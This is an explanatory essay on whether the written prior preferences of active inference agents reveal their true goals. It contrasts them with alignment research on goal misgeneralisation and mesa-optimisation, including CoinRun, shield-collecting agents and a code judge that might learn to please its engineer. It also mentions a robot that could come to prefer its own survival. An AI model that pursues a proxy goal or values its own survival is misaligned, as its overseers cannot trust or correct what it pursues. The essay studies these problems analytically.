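# Whether explicit prior preferences reveal the true goals of active inference agents

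## How an active inference agent chooses, and what its preferences specify

Active inference is a theory that treats perception and action as probabilistic inference. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues developed it as an account of the brain, and engineers have since applied it to artificial agents. An active inference agent has a probabilistic model of its world, called the generative model, which covers the states the world might be in, the observations each state would produce and the effects of the agent's own actions. The agent uses this model to infer what state the world is probably in and predict where each available course of action would lead. It then favours the course with the lowest score, called the expected free energy.

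An active inference agent has an explicit probability distribution over outcomes, called its prior preferences, whereas most artificial agents that learn by trial and error take their goals from a reward signal. The distribution gives preferred outcomes higher probability. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) describes it as determining the agent's goal in its environment. If this is right, a person can learn the agent's goal by reading the distribution. Whether that works depends on how the distribution affects the agent's choices and on what the person means by the agent's goal.

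### A robot at a fork

A robot with a low battery, for example, must choose between two corridors. The left corridor leads to an old charger that works six times out of ten. The right one leads to a new charger that either always works or never does, and the robot's model gives those two possibilities equal odds. The robot's only sensor is a lamp that reads "charging" or "not charging".

A hidden state is something the agent must infer because it cannot observe it directly. Here, each hidden state combines the robot's position (the fork, the left end or the right end) with the condition of the new charger, giving six states. A policy is a sequence of actions, and this robot has two one-action policies, going left and going right. (In work on neural networks, "policy" can also mean a learned mapping from situations to actions.) The rest of the agent consists of five arrays of probabilities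 and one number.

| Part | What it holds | In the robot |
|---|---|---|
| A, likelihood | The probability of each observation in each state | "Charging" has probability 0.6 at the left end; at the right end 1 if the new charger works and 0 if it is dead; at the fork 0 |
| B, dynamics | How each action changes the state | Each action moves the robot to that end; neither affects the chargers |
| C, prior preferences | A probability for each outcome, high for preferred ones | "Charging" 0.9, "not charging" 0.1 |
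| D, initial beliefs | The probability of each state at the start | Certainly at the fork; new charger working, 0.5 |
| E, habit prior | A probability for each policy, regardless of its expected outcomes | 0.5 for each corridor |
| γ, policy precision | How strongly expected free energy, as against habit, determines the choice | 1 |

"Belief" in this literature just means a probability distribution, as Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020) note in *Active inference on discrete state-spaces*. The letter C usually denotes the preferences, but notation varies between papers. Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues (2016), in *Active inference and learning*, use U for the preferences and C for a set of habitual transitions between states, so a reader who assumed the usual notation would mistake that model's habits for its preferences.

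Writing preferences as probabilities builds deliberate optimism into the model. Preferred observations are marked as more likely, so courses of action that would produce them become more plausible to the agent. The logarithm of the probability plays the role that reward plays in other frameworks. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, makes the link explicit by setting the preference for an outcome proportional to e raised to the power of its reward. In a simulated maze, Friston and colleagues gave food a utility of 3 and a neutral outcome a utility of 0, which makes food e³, or about 20, times as probable under the preferences. For the robot the ratio is 9 to 1, a difference of about 2.2 nats (the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms). Because preferences are in the same unit as information, the agent can add the two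 together.

### One decision

Da Costa and colleagues divide the agent's activity into a repeating cycle in which a stimulus arrives and the agent infers its causes, plans, and acts. At the fork, the lamp reads "not charging". The robot uses A to combine this reading with its initial beliefs D and infer the state. The lamp would read "not charging" at the fork whatever the condition of the new charger, so the odds on the new charger stay even.

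The robot next predicts the result of each policy, using B to predict its position and A to predict the reading there. Going left yields "charging" with probability 0.6. Going right yields it with probability 0.5, because going right is equally likely to be certain to succeed or certain to fail.

The robot then scores each policy, π, by its expected free energy:

G(π) = −𝔼[ln P(o)] − expected information gain

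P(o) is the probability that the preference distribution C gives to an outcome o, and ln is the natural logarithm. The symbol 𝔼, which is unrelated to the habit prior E, means an average over the outcomes the robot predicts under π, weighted by their predicted probabilities. The average 𝔼[ln P(o)] is the policy's pragmatic value, which is higher when the predicted outcomes are more probable under C. The expected information gain is its epistemic value. To compute it, the agent works out what it would believe about the hidden states after each possible observation. It then uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions, to measure how far that belief is from the one it would hold without the observation. The epistemic value is the average of this divergence over the predicted observations. Both values have a minus sign in G because a lower G is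 better. Many papers rearrange G into two other terms, risk and ambiguity.

The pragmatic value of the left corridor is 0.6 × ln 0.9 + 0.4 × ln 0.1, or about −0.98. For the right corridor it is 0.5 × ln 0.9 + 0.5 × ln 0.1, or about −1.20, so the robot should go left on pragmatic value alone. But going left has an information gain of zero, because the old charger's behaviour gives no information about the new one. Going right permanently settles a 50/50 question about the new charger, for a gain of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. The expected free energies are 0.98 for left and 0.51 for right.

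A second formula turns these scores into a choice:

Q(π) = softmax(ln E(π) − F(π) − γG(π))

Q(π) is the probability the agent gives to policy π. The softmax function turns a list of numbers into probabilities by raising e to the power of each number and dividing by the total. E(π) is the habit prior for the policy, and γ multiplies G before the comparison with habit. F(π) is the policy's variational free energy, which measures how badly the policy accounts for the observations the agent has already made. *Epistemic Communities under Active Inference* treats F as the evidence for a policy, considered alongside the prior. F matters once a policy is under way. If the agent has seen things it would be unlikely to see while going left, F rises for every policy that starts by going left. The agents that Torresan and colleagues built have no access to their own past actions and must infer them from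 their observations, so in those agents F substantially affects the probabilities of policies.

At the fork, the robot has not moved yet, so F is the same for both policies and cancels. The habit prior is flat, so it cancels too. With γ at 1, the formula reduces to softmax(−G), which gives the right corridor a probability of 62 per cent and the left 38 per cent. The robot will therefore probably go right, even though the charger there is less likely to charge it.

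The agent still needs a rule for turning these probabilities into an action. It can draw a policy at random in proportion to Q(π). Torresan and colleagues, like Da Costa and colleagues, instead add up the probabilities of all the policies that begin with each possible next action, and take the action with the highest total. Some of Torresan and colleagues' agents gave their highest probability to a policy that would have missed the goal, but usually reached it anyway because the combined probabilities of other policies gave the right step the highest total.

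### Where the preferences enter

Published models often omit parts of the full formula. Heins's software tutorial, *Tutorial 1*, introduces A, B, C and D as the main components, and *Beyond the Post Hoc User Study* (2026) lists the same four as the standard specification. Da Costa and colleagues use softmax(−G) in their main text, add E and F in a footnote, and introduce γ in an appendix. (The footnote subtracts the habit term, but if E is a probability, the term must be added to make a habitual policy more likely.) *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) keeps E and leaves out γ. Torresan and colleagues, and *Unveiling the Aha! moment*, use softmax(−G − F), which is equivalent to a flat E and a γ of 1. These defaults are sensible, but they are still settings. An agent whose designer never mentioned habit has a habit prior that favours no policy over another.

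In the full formula, C appears only as P(o) in the pragmatic value, and not in the information gain, E, F or γ. The pragmatic value also depends on A, B and the robot's beliefs about the current state, because it is an average over the outcomes the robot predicts from them. Holding C at 0.9 and 0.1 while changing the rest shows the effect.

| What changes, with C the same throughout | Left | Right |
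|---|---|---|
| Nothing (flat E, γ = 1) | 38% | 62% |
| Expected information gain left out of G | 55% | 45% |
| Habit prior of 0.8 for left | 71% | 29% |
| Habit prior of 0.8 for left, γ = 4 | 38% | 62% |
| Robot already knows the new charger is dead | 79% | 21% |

C alone is not enough to predict which corridor any of these robots would favour. Robots with different internal parameters can also behave the same way. For example, the robot with a strong habit and a high γ splits its choices in the same proportion as the robot with neither.

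γ controls how strongly the preferences affect the agent's choice of policy. Smaller values make the choice more random, as *Branching Time Active Inference* (2021) notes, and very large values make the agent choose the policy with the lowest G almost every time. At γ = 0, neither the expected free energy nor C affects the choice. The agent's preference distribution would still be legible, but it would have no effect on its behavior.

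C enters directly only once, but it can also affect choice indirectly through γ and E. In some models the agent infers γ. *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* gives γ a prior distribution and has it rise when expected free energy, G, is low. Since G contains C, the preferences then influence γ as well. An agent can also learn its habit prior, E, from the policies it has followed before, so E partly reflects earlier choices that C influenced. These indirect effects make C, E and γ harder to tell apart, since an inspector cannot recover the current value of E or γ from C alone. The terminology also blurs the distinction. *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* at one point describes E as "prior preferences over policies", and in one of its simulations E encodes the routes that a maze allows, which is a preference only in a loose sense.

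In a maze simulated by Friston and colleagues, a rat's behaviour changes over a run of trials because its beliefs change, while its preferences stay the same. The rat starts at the centre of a T-shaped maze with food in either the left or the right arm, and a cue in the lower arm shows which. It has two moves and cannot leave a side arm once inside. Food has a utility of 3, an empty side arm −3, and everything else, including the cue, 0. For the first 20 of 32 trials, the rat goes to the cue and then to the food. By then the food has been on the same side for so long that the rat's initial beliefs about its location have settled, and it starts to go straight there. An observer who saw only the early trials and had no access to the model might well have listed the cue among the rat's goals.

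There is also some dispute about the score itself. Kenny (2025), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, argues that active inference does not need expected free energy, and derives both perception and action from a single divergence between the agent's predictions and its model. For action, that criterion differs from a version of expected free energy by an extra entropy term. So two agents might share a preference distribution and still minimise different quantities because their designers followed different papers.

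### Four meanings of "true goal"

Whether the preferences reveal an agent's true goal depends on which of several things "true goal" means.

An agent's true goal might mean what its designer intended. If the robot's designer wanted it to keep enough charge to deliver the post, C doesn't capture that aim. C covers only the lamp, so a lamp stuck on "charging" would satisfy it while the battery ran flat. Torresan and colleagues compare writing a preference distribution to designing a reward function, and either can miss what the designer cared about. Their experiment also shows that the same aim can be written as different preference distributions. The agents had to cross a three-by-three grid from the top left tile to the bottom right, and the researchers wrote this aim in four ways. The distributions differed in whether they put nearly all the probability on one tile or spread it according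 to distance, and in whether they stayed the same at every step or set an intermediate target for each. With sharp preferences and intermediate targets, all ten agents reached the corner in every episode from the eighth onwards. Without intermediate targets, agents with sharp preferences and agents with spread-out ones still failed in some episodes. Someone who read one of the intermediate targets would have found a tile that the designers cared about only as a stop on the way to the corner.

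The agent's true goals could also be defined as its stated preferences, C exactly as written. Inspecting C then reveals the goals by definition, provided the inspector has found the right array and knows whether it covers observations or states, and at which time steps. This is a modest result, but it is more than we could learn by inspecting an agent whose objective nobody wrote down.

Others would say that an agent's goal is whatever it minimises. On this reading the robot's goal includes finding out about the new charger, since that is what sends it right. Wei observes that the information term can leave an agent "distracted" from task reward. In Torresan and colleagues' grid, agents without intermediate targets sometimes gave a better expected free energy to routes that missed the corner than to routes that reached it. The agents had seldom tried the failing routes and had only vague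 predictions of where they led. A vague prediction counts as closer to a sharp preference than a confident prediction of the wrong tile, and even a good route passes through several wrong tiles. But the information term may not be a goal of its own. Wei's main result is that an agent using expected free energy plans as though it would never update its beliefs on later observations, and that the information term makes up for some of the resulting loss, measured against an ideal planner with the same rewards. The information term would then serve the stated preferences. On either view, C is only one ingredient of the full quantity, and an inspector needs the others too.

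The remaining sense is the effective goal, an outcome the agent keeps steering towards when circumstances change. In the theory's account of living things, this matches the preferences by definition, because Da Costa and colleagues identify an organism's preferences with the distribution of states to which it returns after a disturbance. In a built agent the two may not match, because a designer sets C, while the states the agent returns to depend on how it behaves. For example, the robot could have a habit prior of 0.99 for the left corridor, with γ still at 1. If the old charger is then removed, the new one is repaired, and the robot's model registers both changes, expected free energy favours the right corridor by 9 to 1. Habit favours the left by 99 to 1, so the robot goes left eleven times out of twelve, to a bare wall, even though its preferences still assign 0.9 to "charging".

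## The case that explicit preferences show an agent's goals

Someone who inspected only C would expect the robot with the strong habit to head for the working charger. Someone who inspected the whole model would also find the habit, and could work out that the robot will usually drive to the bare wall. Researchers who call active inference agents transparent may mean either that reading C reveals the agent's goal, or that reading the whole generative model lets someone explain each of the agent's actions. The published arguments mostly support the second, more modest claim, although some of their wording suggests the stronger one.

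### Reading the goal from C

The strong claim rests on how the framework defines a preference. *Hierarchical Active Inference* (2018), a paper on motivation and control, equates an outcome's incentive value with its prior log probability. If that is right, an inspector has no further quantity to look for behind C, and "charging" matters to the robot exactly as much as the ratio of 9 to 1 implies. Torresan and colleagues point out, though, that researchers have hardly studied how a designer should specify C.

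Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, describe the preferences as the agent's desires. They follow David Hume's tradition, in which beliefs are meant to match the world and desires are meant to change it. The robot can believe that its lamp reads "not charging" while C gives "charging" a probability of 0.9, and the gap between the two affects which policy the robot selects. Philosophers dispute whether a system built entirely on prediction has desires, since its preferences and its predictions are both probabilities. An engineer inspecting the robot can mostly ignore this dispute, because C is a separate array that the engineer can read or change without changing the robot's beliefs about chargers.

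The best reason to take the strong claim seriously is that the agent uses C every time it chooses. For example, the robot that already knows the new charger is dead goes left 79 per cent of the time. If an engineer swaps the two numbers in C, so that "not charging" has the 0.9, the robot goes right 79 per cent of the time from its next decision onwards, without any retraining.

The transparency view is right that an agent which looks up a written preference distribution whenever it chooses an action is easier to inspect than some neural networks trained on reward. Training such a network adjusts its weights so that actions which earned reward become more likely. In the simplest case, the finished network takes in an observation and outputs an action without consulting the reward function, and the robot that runs it may not carry a copy. Editing the reward function after training would then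 not change the robot's behaviour. Reading it would show what the training rewarded, which may or may not be what the network now pursues.

But a conventional planner that looks up a table of rewards before each move has the same advantage, and an active inference agent can lose it if a neural network learns to pick its actions directly. The advantage comes from writing the objective down and using it to choose actions, whatever theory the agent is based on. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) claims that any reinforcement learning agent meeting its assumptions behaves like some active inference agent, but knowing this would not make the original agent's network any easier to interpret.

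Da Costa and colleagues also argue that reward functions tend to include things that are not goals. Their example is a maze with the same layout as the rat's, cue included, in which one upper arm pays $1,000 for each time step spent there and the other costs $1,000. At first every location has an expected reward of zero, so an agent that maximises expected reward has no reason to visit the cue. The designer could fix this by charging $1 for staying in the middle and raising the loss to $1,001. But there is no reason to choose $1,001 over $1,005, and in a more complex environment the choice could affect behaviour unexpectedly. Da Costa and colleagues would rather leave the reward at its true value and let expected free energy produce the curiosity and caution. The written preferences would then contain only what the designer wanted.

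That would be a real help to someone trying to read them, but the maze doesn't seem to bear it out. The paper has the active inference agent going to the cue first, because the upper arms are risky. On the paper's own numbers, though, the log preferences for the two possible outcomes in an upper arm are equal and opposite, so they average to zero, the same as for the cue. The rest of the score does not separate the two options either, since both reveal where the money is. The designer would have to make the loss slightly worse than the gain, just as with the reward function. (That a reader can check this with a pencil is, in fairness, a point for the modest claim.)

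### Explaining actions from the whole model

Albarracin, Hipólito and colleagues (2023), in *Designing explainable artificial intelligence with active inference*, begin with the common complaint that people can see a deep neural network's inputs and outputs but struggle to explain how one led to the other. They argue that the factors in a generative model, by contrast, have explicit labels, so a user can read their contributions "directly off its structure", and that committing to such a model "dissolves the explainability problem", at least "at one level".

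This is probably the boldest sentence in the transparency literature, and it supports the modest claim. Albarracin and colleagues justify it by saying that an observer has direct access to the agent's beliefs and to the way it updates them, so their reason does not involve goals. They also note that most machine learning systems cannot report how confident they are in a decision. The robot's model explicitly gives the new charger even odds of working, so an inspector can see that the robot did not know whether the charger worked when it went right.

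Wilson and colleagues describe an "agentic action chain" in which the agent updates its beliefs, uses its preferences to calculate expected free energy, selects a policy and acts on it. They say an observer can inspect each component and reconstruct why the agent acted as it did.

If the robot at the original fork goes right, its owner can trace the choice to what the robot expected to learn about the new charger, which outweighed the slightly lower chance of charging. The owner can test this explanation by removing the information gain and rerunning the calculation, and the robot then favours the left corridor.

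C is only one part of that explanation, as one would expect from the philosophy that Wilson and colleagues draw on. They take from Donald Davidson the idea that explaining an action means finding the belief and the desire that together caused it. In their example, someone turns on a light to get to the fridge because they want to eat and believe the fridge is in the kitchen. Wanting to eat would not explain the action without that belief.

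*Active Inference as a Model of Agency* makes a more general argument for the modest claim, which is that all differences in behaviour are explicit in differences in the world model. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) similarly describes an agent's internal activity and actions as a function "of and only of the generative model". If two such agents have had the same experiences but assign different probabilities to their next actions, their models must differ somewhere. Comparing the models will reveal the difference, but it need not be in the preferences.

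A prediction model, which covers what would follow from each action, and a preference model completely describe the agents in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*. These agents have no separate habit prior or policy precision, which leaves fewer ways for their goals to differ from their explicit preferences. C is therefore more informative than under the full formula, though an inspector still needs the predictions. The paper also states that users can explicitly encode an agent's commitments and goals in the world model, which is as close as it comes to the strong claim. It cites *How Active Inference Could Help Revolutionise Robotics* (2022) for the idea that this makes decisions safe and explainable. That perspective article lists an "explicit, explainable and interpretable world model" among the framework's advantages. Neither passage implies that the encoded goals are all that drives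 the agent.

Preferences can also change after they are written. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* includes a mathematical sketch of Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, in which a robot starts with a preference for little or no harm to a person and is indifferent to everything else. It could then learn preferences for obeying orders and for its own survival, because both help it prevent harm. Nobody has built this robot, and Da Costa and colleagues offer the laws as an illustration, not a practical solution. But an inspector who read the robot's preferences at the start would find nothing about the robot's survival, and would need to read them again later.

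Reading even a fixed model takes some skill. Albarracin and colleagues promise auditability to a user who is "fluent in the operation of such models", and their notation shows why fluency matters. They use C for preferred outcomes and E for a prior preference for courses of action, so someone checking "the preferences" would need to know that the term covers two arrays. In one of their diagrams, γ is the precision of the likelihood, which governs how much weight the agent gives its observations, not how strongly it follows expected free energy.

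Albarracin and colleagues propose an agent that explains itself to people who can't read its arrays. Its lowest level would choose actions, a second level would take the first level's conclusions as data and model the agent's attention, and a third would represent where that attention was directed. An interface, perhaps a large language model, would translate all this into ordinary language. But they count large language models among the black boxes, so users would rely on an interface whose workings nobody can read the way an auditor can read the arrays. An auditor could at least compare the translation with the arrays.

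To learn an agent's goal from C, a reader who understands the mathematics must also be able to interpret the variables. Wilson and colleagues distinguish mechanistic transparency, which means that every variable has a defined role in the probability calculation, from semantic transparency, which means that people can interpret the variables. They expect explanations to work better where each state variable corresponds to one meaningful feature of the environment. The robot's designer arranged that by hand, with one variable for position and one for the condition of the new charger. An agent could have a well-defined C over outcomes that no person could name, and reading C would then reveal very little about its goal.

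When an active inference agent behaves unexpectedly, Wilson and colleagues attribute this to "mis-specified beliefs, unusual preferences, or incorrect model assumptions". In their view, the decision mechanism is never at fault, because it always optimises expected free energy. This is hard to reconcile with the strong claim, because if beliefs and model assumptions can each produce surprising behaviour, someone who has read only C should expect the agent to surprise them.

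The list may also be incomplete. The robot that drives to the bare wall has correct beliefs about both chargers and an ordinary preference for charging, so "incorrect model assumptions" would cover its case only if the term included strong habits. A robot that draws its policy at random goes left at the original fork 38 per cent of the time, even though its model has no errors.

### Governing agents through their preferences

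Wilson and colleagues also argue that the right way to govern an agent depends on its empowerment, a measure of how much control its actions give it over what it will observe next. They calculate this measure for a small simulated maze. They argue that an agent with no empowerment responds only to physical constraints, and that one with an intermediate amount responds to direct outside controls and to changes in its preferences. For the most empowered agents, they think governance has to engage the agent's own model, through social or normative influence or by adjusting its preferences.

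Adjusting C to change behaviour is harder than using it to explain an action, because a regulator has to know in advance how the behaviour will change. Swapping the numbers in C reversed the behaviour of the robot that knew the new charger was dead. The same swap hardly affects the robot with the 0.99 habit, which drives to the wall 92 per cent of the time before the swap and 99.9 per cent after it. A regulator would need access to the whole model, not just C, to discover this beforehand by running a copy with the new preferences.

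The empowerment calculation does not help determine how well this kind of governance would work. Wilson and colleagues chose a form of empowerment that covers everything the agent could do, regardless of what it prefers. A regulator's edits to C would therefore not change the figure if the agent's beliefs and location stayed fixed.

### Who makes the case, and on what evidence

Several of these researchers have worked for VERSES, a company that developed active inference systems. The 2023 paper by Albarracin and colleagues lists VERSES as an affiliation for all seven authors, and the company paid for its open access publication. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* lists VERSES for none of its four authors, although *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* lists it for two of them, Da Costa and Friston.

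Nobody lists VERSES AI in the 2026 paper by Wilson and colleagues either, and the paper declares no competing interests. But the company's *VERSES Monthly Newsletter October 2025* (2025) lists Albarracin as Director of Research Strategy and Product Integration, and Friston was its chief science officer until June 2026, two months after the paper appeared. Both of them and their co-author Axel Constant are among the inventors on a patent filed by the company, *Method and system for specifying an active inference based agent using natural language* (Petersen, Heins and colleagues, 2025). In the statement announcing Friston's resignation, VERSES AI (2026) said it would end its AI research and development for lack of capital.

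These connections are a reason to check the arguments, which anyone can do because they concern published formulas. The lack of experiments is a bigger problem. Albarracin and colleagues propose an architecture but do not test it. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* compares decision rules in its maze, and Wilson and colleagues calculate empowerment in theirs. None of these papers reports a test in which auditors used an agent's model, or C alone, to predict what the agent would do. A patient person could do the sums for the robot at the fork by hand, but nobody has measured how well a fluent auditor would manage with a model large enough to be useful.

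## The case that a written objective does not fix the learned goal

Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have a standard reason to doubt that a written objective reveals a system's goal. They argue that a neural network can be trained on a correct reward function that anyone can read and still pursue something else. Most of their examples come from reinforcement learning, which trains systems on reward.

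### How training can settle on another goal

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimised to do from what it optimises for, if it optimises for anything. A bottle cap keeps water in because a person designed it to, but the cap doesn't search for ways to do so. Training plays roughly the designer's role for a network. The learning algorithm searches for weights that score well on the written objective, but the finished network need not use that objective.

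Several different networks may score equally well on the same objective. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in all of these mazes, so the reward does not determine which goal the agent learns. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) makes the general point that two settings of a network's parameters can both do well on the training data and then behave differently on new data. Which one training finds depends on the network's inductive biases (its tendency to pick up some patterns more readily than others) and on chance, such as its random initial weights. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, the agent's behaviour would therefore depend on factors that are not part of the reward function.

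An agent that skilfully makes its way to the red furniture shows goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Shah and colleagues add that the agent must have been capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation, so an agent that merely bumps into walls does not count. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes this from goal misspecification, where the designer writes down an imperfect objective. A designer might avoid misspecification by taking more care over the objective, but here the reward for reaching doors was already correct.

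Mesa-optimisation concerns how a network works inside, rather than what an agent does, which is the concern of goal misgeneralisation. Hubinger and colleagues use the term for cases where training produces a network that itself searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on its own objective. Either can occur without the other. A network could head for red things by something like reflex, without searching, and a network that does search could be searching for exactly what its designer wanted.

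Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimisation mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, and gave a toy model of why varied environments would encourage it. Suppose training has a total optimisation effort P to divide among N situations, and producing a network that can do an amount x of its own searching uses f(x) of that effort. Each situation then gets (P − f(x))/N from training and x from the network. As N grows, the first term shrinks and the second does not, so producing a network that searches becomes more worthwhile. They admitted that the model rests on questionable simplifications.

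### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their best-known one uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. They trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps, always with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level as capably as before.

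The agent did much better at going for the coin when as few as 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins, and a larger share helped more. *CoinRun* (2023), a reply, describes a different kind of agent that trained with the coin always on the right, then kept learning without reward information in levels where the coin had moved. The paper reports that this agent generalised to the coin correctly. So a network trained on an ambiguous objective can still learn the intended goal, but the objective alone doesn't determine which goal it learns.

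The original agent's behaviour fits at least two goals, moving right and reaching the wall. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to distinguish between them. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there, which favours the goal of moving right.

The CoinRun test also shows that inspecting part of an agent can lead to a wrong prediction of what it will do. The agent had an actor that picks actions and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic helps train the actor, but the trained actor doesn't use it. Across 950 images from the game, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The estimate was highest just before the wall, so someone relying on the critic would have expected the agent to stop there, but the actor ran straight through. Someone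 relying on the reward function would also have been wrong, because they would have expected the agent to go for the coin.

Calling such behaviour "pursuing a goal" requires a way to distinguish it from malfunction. Langosco and colleagues propose comparing how likely a goal-seeking agent would be to produce a given path with how likely a simple device that only maps observations to actions would be to produce it. In a small grid world, they calculated a 0.9999 probability that a path to the goal's former location came from an agent. The probability was only 0.07 for a path from a policy that had memorised one route and got lost when it left that route. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments, so for CoinRun they relied on observing the agent's behaviour.

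It is also hard to predict which goal an agent will learn. In another of their experiments, an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite tendency in their own mazes. They trained 108 agents to reach either one goal object, such as a red cross, or two in succession, and then offered each agent every pair from a set of 24 objects.

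The training did not specify how to choose between two objects, yet the agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent. In about 90 per cent of held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. These are preferences in the ordinary sense, though nobody wrote them down. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after a second stage with a different goal, so the latest reward function would not fully describe an agent's preferences even if the agent had learned its current task well.

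### How rare the revealing cases can be

In the red-door story, the two goals are exactly equivalent in training, but an agent can also learn the wrong goal when they are not. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it, with shields available for protection. Its training episodes lasted only 25 steps, during which monsters were nearly always present and shields were worth having. In episodes of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. It had earned rewards for apples but never for shields, so its experience contained the information needed to tell the two goals apart, but pursuing the wrong one reduced its reward very little during training. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps met enough monster-free situations to avoid the problem.

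In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) work out when training includes too few situations that separate the true goal from a proxy goal, one that usually calls for the same behaviour. Suppose a mouse should find cheese in a maze, and the cheese is usually in the top left corner. Going to the corner is then a proxy goal. Call a maze "distinguishing" if a mouse can pursue the proxy perfectly and still fall short of the best possible reward by more than some amount d. (The paper writes C for this amount, but it is unrelated to the C that denotes preferences in active inference.) A fraction α of the training mazes are distinguishing, as are a larger fraction β of the mazes the mouse meets afterwards. The total reward in any maze lies between 0 and 1.

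Ordinary reinforcement learning optimises average reward over the training mazes, but in practice it stops short of the maximum, say within ε of it. A mouse that always pursues the proxy loses nothing in the non-distinguishing mazes and at most 1 in each of the others, so its average loss is at most α. If α is no bigger than ε, training may stop at this mouse. For example, if the cheese is outside the corner in one training maze in a hundred, the corner-seeking mouse loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.02 of the maximum may produce it. The mouse's average loss after deployment can then exceed βd.

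The alternative they study is minimax expected regret. Regret is the gap between the reward a policy gets in a maze and the highest reward possible there. An adversary picks the mazes where the policy's regret is greatest, and the policy is trained to make that regret as small as possible. Since the mouse can see which maze it is in, a perfect policy would have no regret in any maze. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε in every maze, and so in any mixture of them. The corner-seeking mouse cannot meet this bound, because the adversary would keep choosing mazes with the cheese somewhere else. The proof assumes that the designer can train in mazes that distinguish seeking the cheese from seeking the corner, and that the reward function is right in them.

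Abdel Sadek and colleagues then trained agents in three grid worlds, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. Ordinary training needed a share of about 10 per cent to avoid goal misgeneralisation in two of the worlds and about 1 per cent in the third, so the 2 per cent that worked in CoinRun is not always enough. Methods based on regret usually worked with smaller shares. The strongest used an adversary that could edit levels and was given the exact best achievable reward, and it succeeded in all three worlds at every share above zero tested. But designers can rarely calculate that reward. When the same adversary had to estimate it from the highest score so far, the method did worse than ordinary training in the most complicated world.

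Scoring behaviour carefully does not help if the training situations never separate the goals. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call a training environment ambiguous between two objectives if the same policies are optimal for both under every condition that training includes. They prove a lemma that if the objectives diverge badly under other conditions, and training may produce any agent that performs optimally under the training conditions, then it may produce one that pursues the wrong objective elsewhere. This is because an agent that always pursues the wrong objective is also optimal for the right one during training, so it is among the agents that training may produce.

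One example is a system that learns to judge whether code is correct from an engineer's verdicts, all of which are right. It might learn to predict whether the code is correct, or it might learn to predict what the engineer would say. These goals would produce different judgments only on bugs too subtle for the engineer to catch. An accurate model of the world wouldn't settle which goal the system had learned, because both are compatible with the same model.

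The lemma establishes a possibility but not its probability. Real training methods have inductive biases, which could favour the intended goal. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) provides some evidence that deceptively good performance may be uncommon, though it concerns learned states rather than learned goals. Allchin had networks steer small hidden machines towards a target state and checked whether each network internally tracked the machine's state. For one class of machine, the networks failed to track the state in 86 of 103 cases, but most of these failures also came with poor reward, and high reward without state tracking was rare.

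Friedl and colleagues' main theorem covers only training methods that depend entirely on an agent's behaviour. This limit favours the transparency view, because the theorem does not rule out finding the goal by looking inside the agent.

### Whether the argument applies to an agent that plans with C

In all of these results, the objective helps to select a system and then plays no part in what the system does. A tabular active inference agent, one whose model consists of tables of probabilities like the robot's, uses C each time it makes a choice, and nobody trains it against C. Hubinger and colleagues count planning algorithms as optimisers because they search through plans using an explicit objective. By that standard the robot is an optimiser, but it is not a mesa-optimiser because its designer wrote its objective.

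Suppose that for months the only working charger has been at the right-hand end, and that the robot can see where the charger is. "Go right" and "go to the charger" would have produced identical records, just as "move right" and "get the coin" did in CoinRun. Then someone moves the charger to the left-hand end. With a flat habit prior and γ at 1, and nothing left to find out, the pragmatic value is ln 0.9 for going left and ln 0.1 for going right, so the robot goes left nine times out of ten. The months on the right have left no trace in C. (They could have left one in a learned habit, or in a mistaken belief about the charger that an observer might take for a wrong goal.)

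Suppose planning is too slow, so an engineer trains a small neural network to reproduce the robot's choices from the old records, in which it went right nine times out of ten. Two different networks would fit those records perfectly: one that goes right nine times out of ten wherever the charger is, and one that goes to the charger nine times out of ten. If training produces the first network, the robot will usually drive to a bare wall when the charger moves. C is still in the robot's memory and still gives "charging" a probability of 0.9, but swapping its two numbers would not change what the robot does, because C influenced the network only through the records and the network does not use C when it acts.

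Whether the sceptical argument applies therefore depends on how the agent chooses its actions. If it scores them against the written preferences, the argument fails at its first step, because there is no separately trained policy that could acquire another goal. If a learned component chooses them, as policy networks do in some neural versions of active inference, the argument applies fully to that component, even though the designer has written C correctly and anyone can read it.

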